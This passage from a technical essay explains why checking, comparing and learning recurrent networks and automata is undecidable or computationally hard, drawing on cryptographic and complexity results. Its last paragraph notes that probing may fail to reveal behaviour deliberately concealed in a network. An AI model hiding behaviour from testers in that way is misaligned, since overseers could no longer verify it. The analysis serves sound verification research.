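Marzouk and de la Higuera replace the second network with a single-state probabilistic automaton. Comparing a ReLU network with an automaton is therefore undecidable too, so no general procedure can certify that an automaton extracted from such a network is correct. For the same reason, no algorithm can compute a distance between the network and the automaton. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave the question open for tanh and the sigmoid.

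Comparing generic tanh networks that satisfy the conditions of Albertini and Sontag is easy, because equivalent networks have the same weights up to reordering and sign flips. Their theorem requires that the inputs can be any real numbers, whereas the network that simulates a Turing machine receives the same symbol at every step.

Limiting a network's own memory isn't enough to make the required test length computable if the network can store information elsewhere. The controllers that Papazov and colleagues study have finitely many states, but they write on an unlimited grid. No algorithm can compute, for every pair of these controllers, a test length such that if the two agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on all inputs.

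### The cost of making the question decidable

The base-4 code uses two bits for each stack digit, so a 32-bit fraction on a computer holds only 16 digits, and the simulation fails when the stack grows longer. With fixed precision, the network is a finite automaton, so Moore's bound on the length of test sequences makes equivalence decidable, although the sequences are often far too long to test.

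A fixed horizon also makes the question decidable, because the experimenter can run every sequence up to that length. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that comparing a ReLU network with a probabilistic automaton is EXP-hard in this case, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time. However, they measure time against the number of binary digits in the horizon. A horizon of one trillion has only 40 binary digits, but running a network that long takes a trillion steps. With one symbol and a horizon of 42, the experimenter has only 43 sequences to check, including the empty one.

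With two or more symbols, there can be too many sequences to check even at short horizons. Marzouk and de la Higuera show this with 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy every clause of a formula, where each clause involves three variables. Each string of n bits represents one choice of values. An automaton gives the string a probability that depends on how many clauses it satisfies, while a network gives all strings of that length the same probability. The largest difference between the two exceeds a threshold exactly when some string satisfies every clause. Deciding whether two such models differ by more than a given amount is therefore NP-hard.

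The network in this proof ignores its input, so the result also holds for LSTMs and for networks with only two bits per weight. All the difficulty comes from the automaton, whereas Chen and colleagues prove a result in which it comes from the network. For a network whose string probabilities add up to 1, they show that it is NP-complete to decide whether at least one string of limited length has a probability above a chosen threshold. An experimenter looking for one particular kind of response can face this problem even with full access to the weights.

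### When the answers are enough but the computation isn't feasible

A *pseudorandom function family* contains one function for each secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly. Without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the function's outputs from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage, even if it chooses each input based on earlier outputs.

No efficient learner can succeed on such a family. Suppose an efficient learner could choose its probes and then predict the output on a new input correctly 60% of the time. On truly random outputs, it would be right only 50% of the time. Running the learner and checking its prediction would therefore distinguish the family's outputs from random ones, which contradicts the definition.

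The obstacle here is computation, not the number of probes. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and each one-bit answer rules out about half of the wrong ones, so after 148 answers the chance that any wrong key still fits is about one in a million. But if the family is a good one, no known method finds the right key much faster than trying them all. With a combination lock, in contrast, each candidate is easy to check, but the experimenter needs too many probes.

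In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin and Kharitonov credit Leslie Valiant with using pseudorandom functions to show that general Boolean circuits are hard to predict even with chosen queries. They use public-key encryption to extend this result to simpler classes. Some encryption systems remain secure even if an attacker can have any messages decrypted before trying to decrypt a new one. If the unknown function is the decryption function, each probe is a decryption request, so a learner that could predict the output for a new message would break the system.

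The hard classes include Boolean formulas and finite intersections of automata. An intersection accepts a string only if every one of its automata accepts it. Intersections matter for recurrent networks because a network can run many automata side by side. For example, 400 threshold neurons can track the states of 20 automata with ten states and two input symbols each, using one neuron for each combination of automaton, state and symbol. A single automaton with the same behaviour could need 10^20 states. L\* is efficient only relative to that number, so it may be useless even for a network of moderate size.

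Regular expressions, which describe patterns in strings, are similarly hard to learn because a short expression can stand for a very large automaton. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) proves, under several cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient algorithm learns them for every distribution of inputs, even with membership queries.

### Why automata are hard only without queries

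In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant prove that automata are hard to learn from random examples. They compare the learner to Eve, an eavesdropper. Alice publishes an encryption function, and Bob uses it to send her messages. Eve can use it too, so she can make unlimited examples of encrypted messages paired with their contents. Kearns and Valiant show that if she could learn from these examples to predict the decryption function even slightly better than chance, she could read Bob's messages.

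A learner with membership queries can ask whether an automaton accepts any string it chooses. This is equivalent to having chosen messages decrypted, which an eavesdropper can't do. With these queries, Angluin's method learns automata efficiently, using random examples in place of equivalence queries.

Angluin and Kharitonov explain why the proof for random examples fails when the learner can choose its inputs. The proof's automaton has little memory, so the input repeats the same encrypted message many times. A learner that chooses its own inputs can submit copies that don't match, and the answers may reveal how the automaton works. A small automaton can't check that all the copies are the same, because it would have to store the whole message. An intersection of automata can do this check, with one automaton for each position. It rejects all malformed inputs, so probing with them reveals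 nothing about the secret.

### Neural networks with chosen queries

Similar results hold for neural networks. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes a theorem by Moni Naor and Omer Reingold about circuits of majority gates, which are simple threshold neurons. Five layers of these gates can compute pseudorandom functions if it is hard to factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such circuits, even if it can choose its queries and only has to predict outputs on uniformly random inputs.

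*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) extends this to ReLU networks with real-valued inputs. The problem is still hard for networks of depth six, even though the learner can query any input and only has to predict outputs on normally distributed ones. A ReLU network can output zero when an input is too close to zero to have a clear sign, so real-valued probes don't reveal more than binary ones would.

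These are feedforward networks, but a stacked recurrent network with its recurrent weights set to zero computes the same functions. The hardness therefore also applies to recurrent networks with enough layers. This doesn't contradict the theorem that 2q + 1 exact answers determine an analytic network, because the theorem doesn't bound the time needed to find the network.

### Which assumptions still stand

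The undecidability and EXP-hardness results need no unproved assumption, but the others do. One well-known assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), was that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential. OpenAI announced its own refutation the same week, and Cook (2026) reported a simpler one a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

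Lower bounds that relied on ETH no longer have any support. For example, ETH and the 3-SAT construction above would together have shown that no algorithm can compare a network and a probabilistic automaton on strings of length n in time 2^o(n). But the refutation of ETH doesn't provide a fast algorithm for this comparison.

NP-hardness is unaffected, because refuting ETH doesn't establish that P equals NP (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). The new algorithms are also no help in practice so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer.

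The cryptographic results depend on other problems having no polynomial-time solution:

| Result | Assumed to be hard |
| --- | --- |
| Automata, from random examples | Factoring Blum integers, breaking RSA or recognising quadratic residues |
| Intersections of automata, with queries | Any one of the same three problems |
| Five layers of majority gates, with queries | Factoring Blum integers |
| ReLU networks of depth six, with queries | Decisional Diffie–Hellman, a problem about powers in finite groups |
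| ReLU networks of some larger fixed depth, with queries | Learning with Errors, solving linear equations that contain small random errors |

The refutation of ETH doesn't solve any of these problems in polynomial time. A large quantum computer would solve all of them except Learning with Errors. In August 2026 Daniel Simon proposed a fast quantum algorithm for Learning with Errors in a draft, but fprox (2026), in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, reported within days that critical errors made it unworkable.

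### Are trained networks easier?

All these theorems are about the worst networks in a class, and networks that come from ordinary training may be much easier to identify. There is a good argument for this in the case of pseudorandom functions. Gradient descent is an efficient learner, so if it can train a network to compute a function from examples, that function isn't hard to learn from inputs of that kind. Training on the outputs of a pseudorandom function would therefore fail. However, this argument covers only inputs like the training data and doesn't limit what the network does on other inputs.

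The undecidability theorem is even further from practice, because it needs hidden values of unlimited precision and weights that encode a Turing machine.

Papazov and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They constructed false controllers that match the expert on every input within the training lengths but stop too early on longer ones, so the training data can't rule them out. These controllers need 14 states for binary addition and 38 for multiplication, compared with 11 and 32 for the correct programs, and the larger trained networks had enough capacity to represent them. Yet in each group of six larger configurations, five passed the tests at 5,000 or 1,000 digits. Gradient descent seems biased towards rules that keep working on longer inputs, though Papazov and colleagues can't yet explain why.

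That evidence comes only from arithmetic and simulating Turing machines, and training showed every action of a correct program instead of only its final answers. Success also varied with the training schedule, and one of the two main designs couldn't fit even small training sets for decimal arithmetic. The experimenters already knew the correct algorithm, so they had a guess to check, while someone probing an unknown network would have to come up with one.

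Experiments on other recurrent networks have had mixed results. The method of Weiss and colleagues quickly recovered most of the randomly generated automata but failed on the email network. Networks that Huang and colleagues trained in the same way often diverged on longer trials. Evidence from ordinary training also gives little reassurance that probing will find a behaviour that someone has deliberately concealed in a network.
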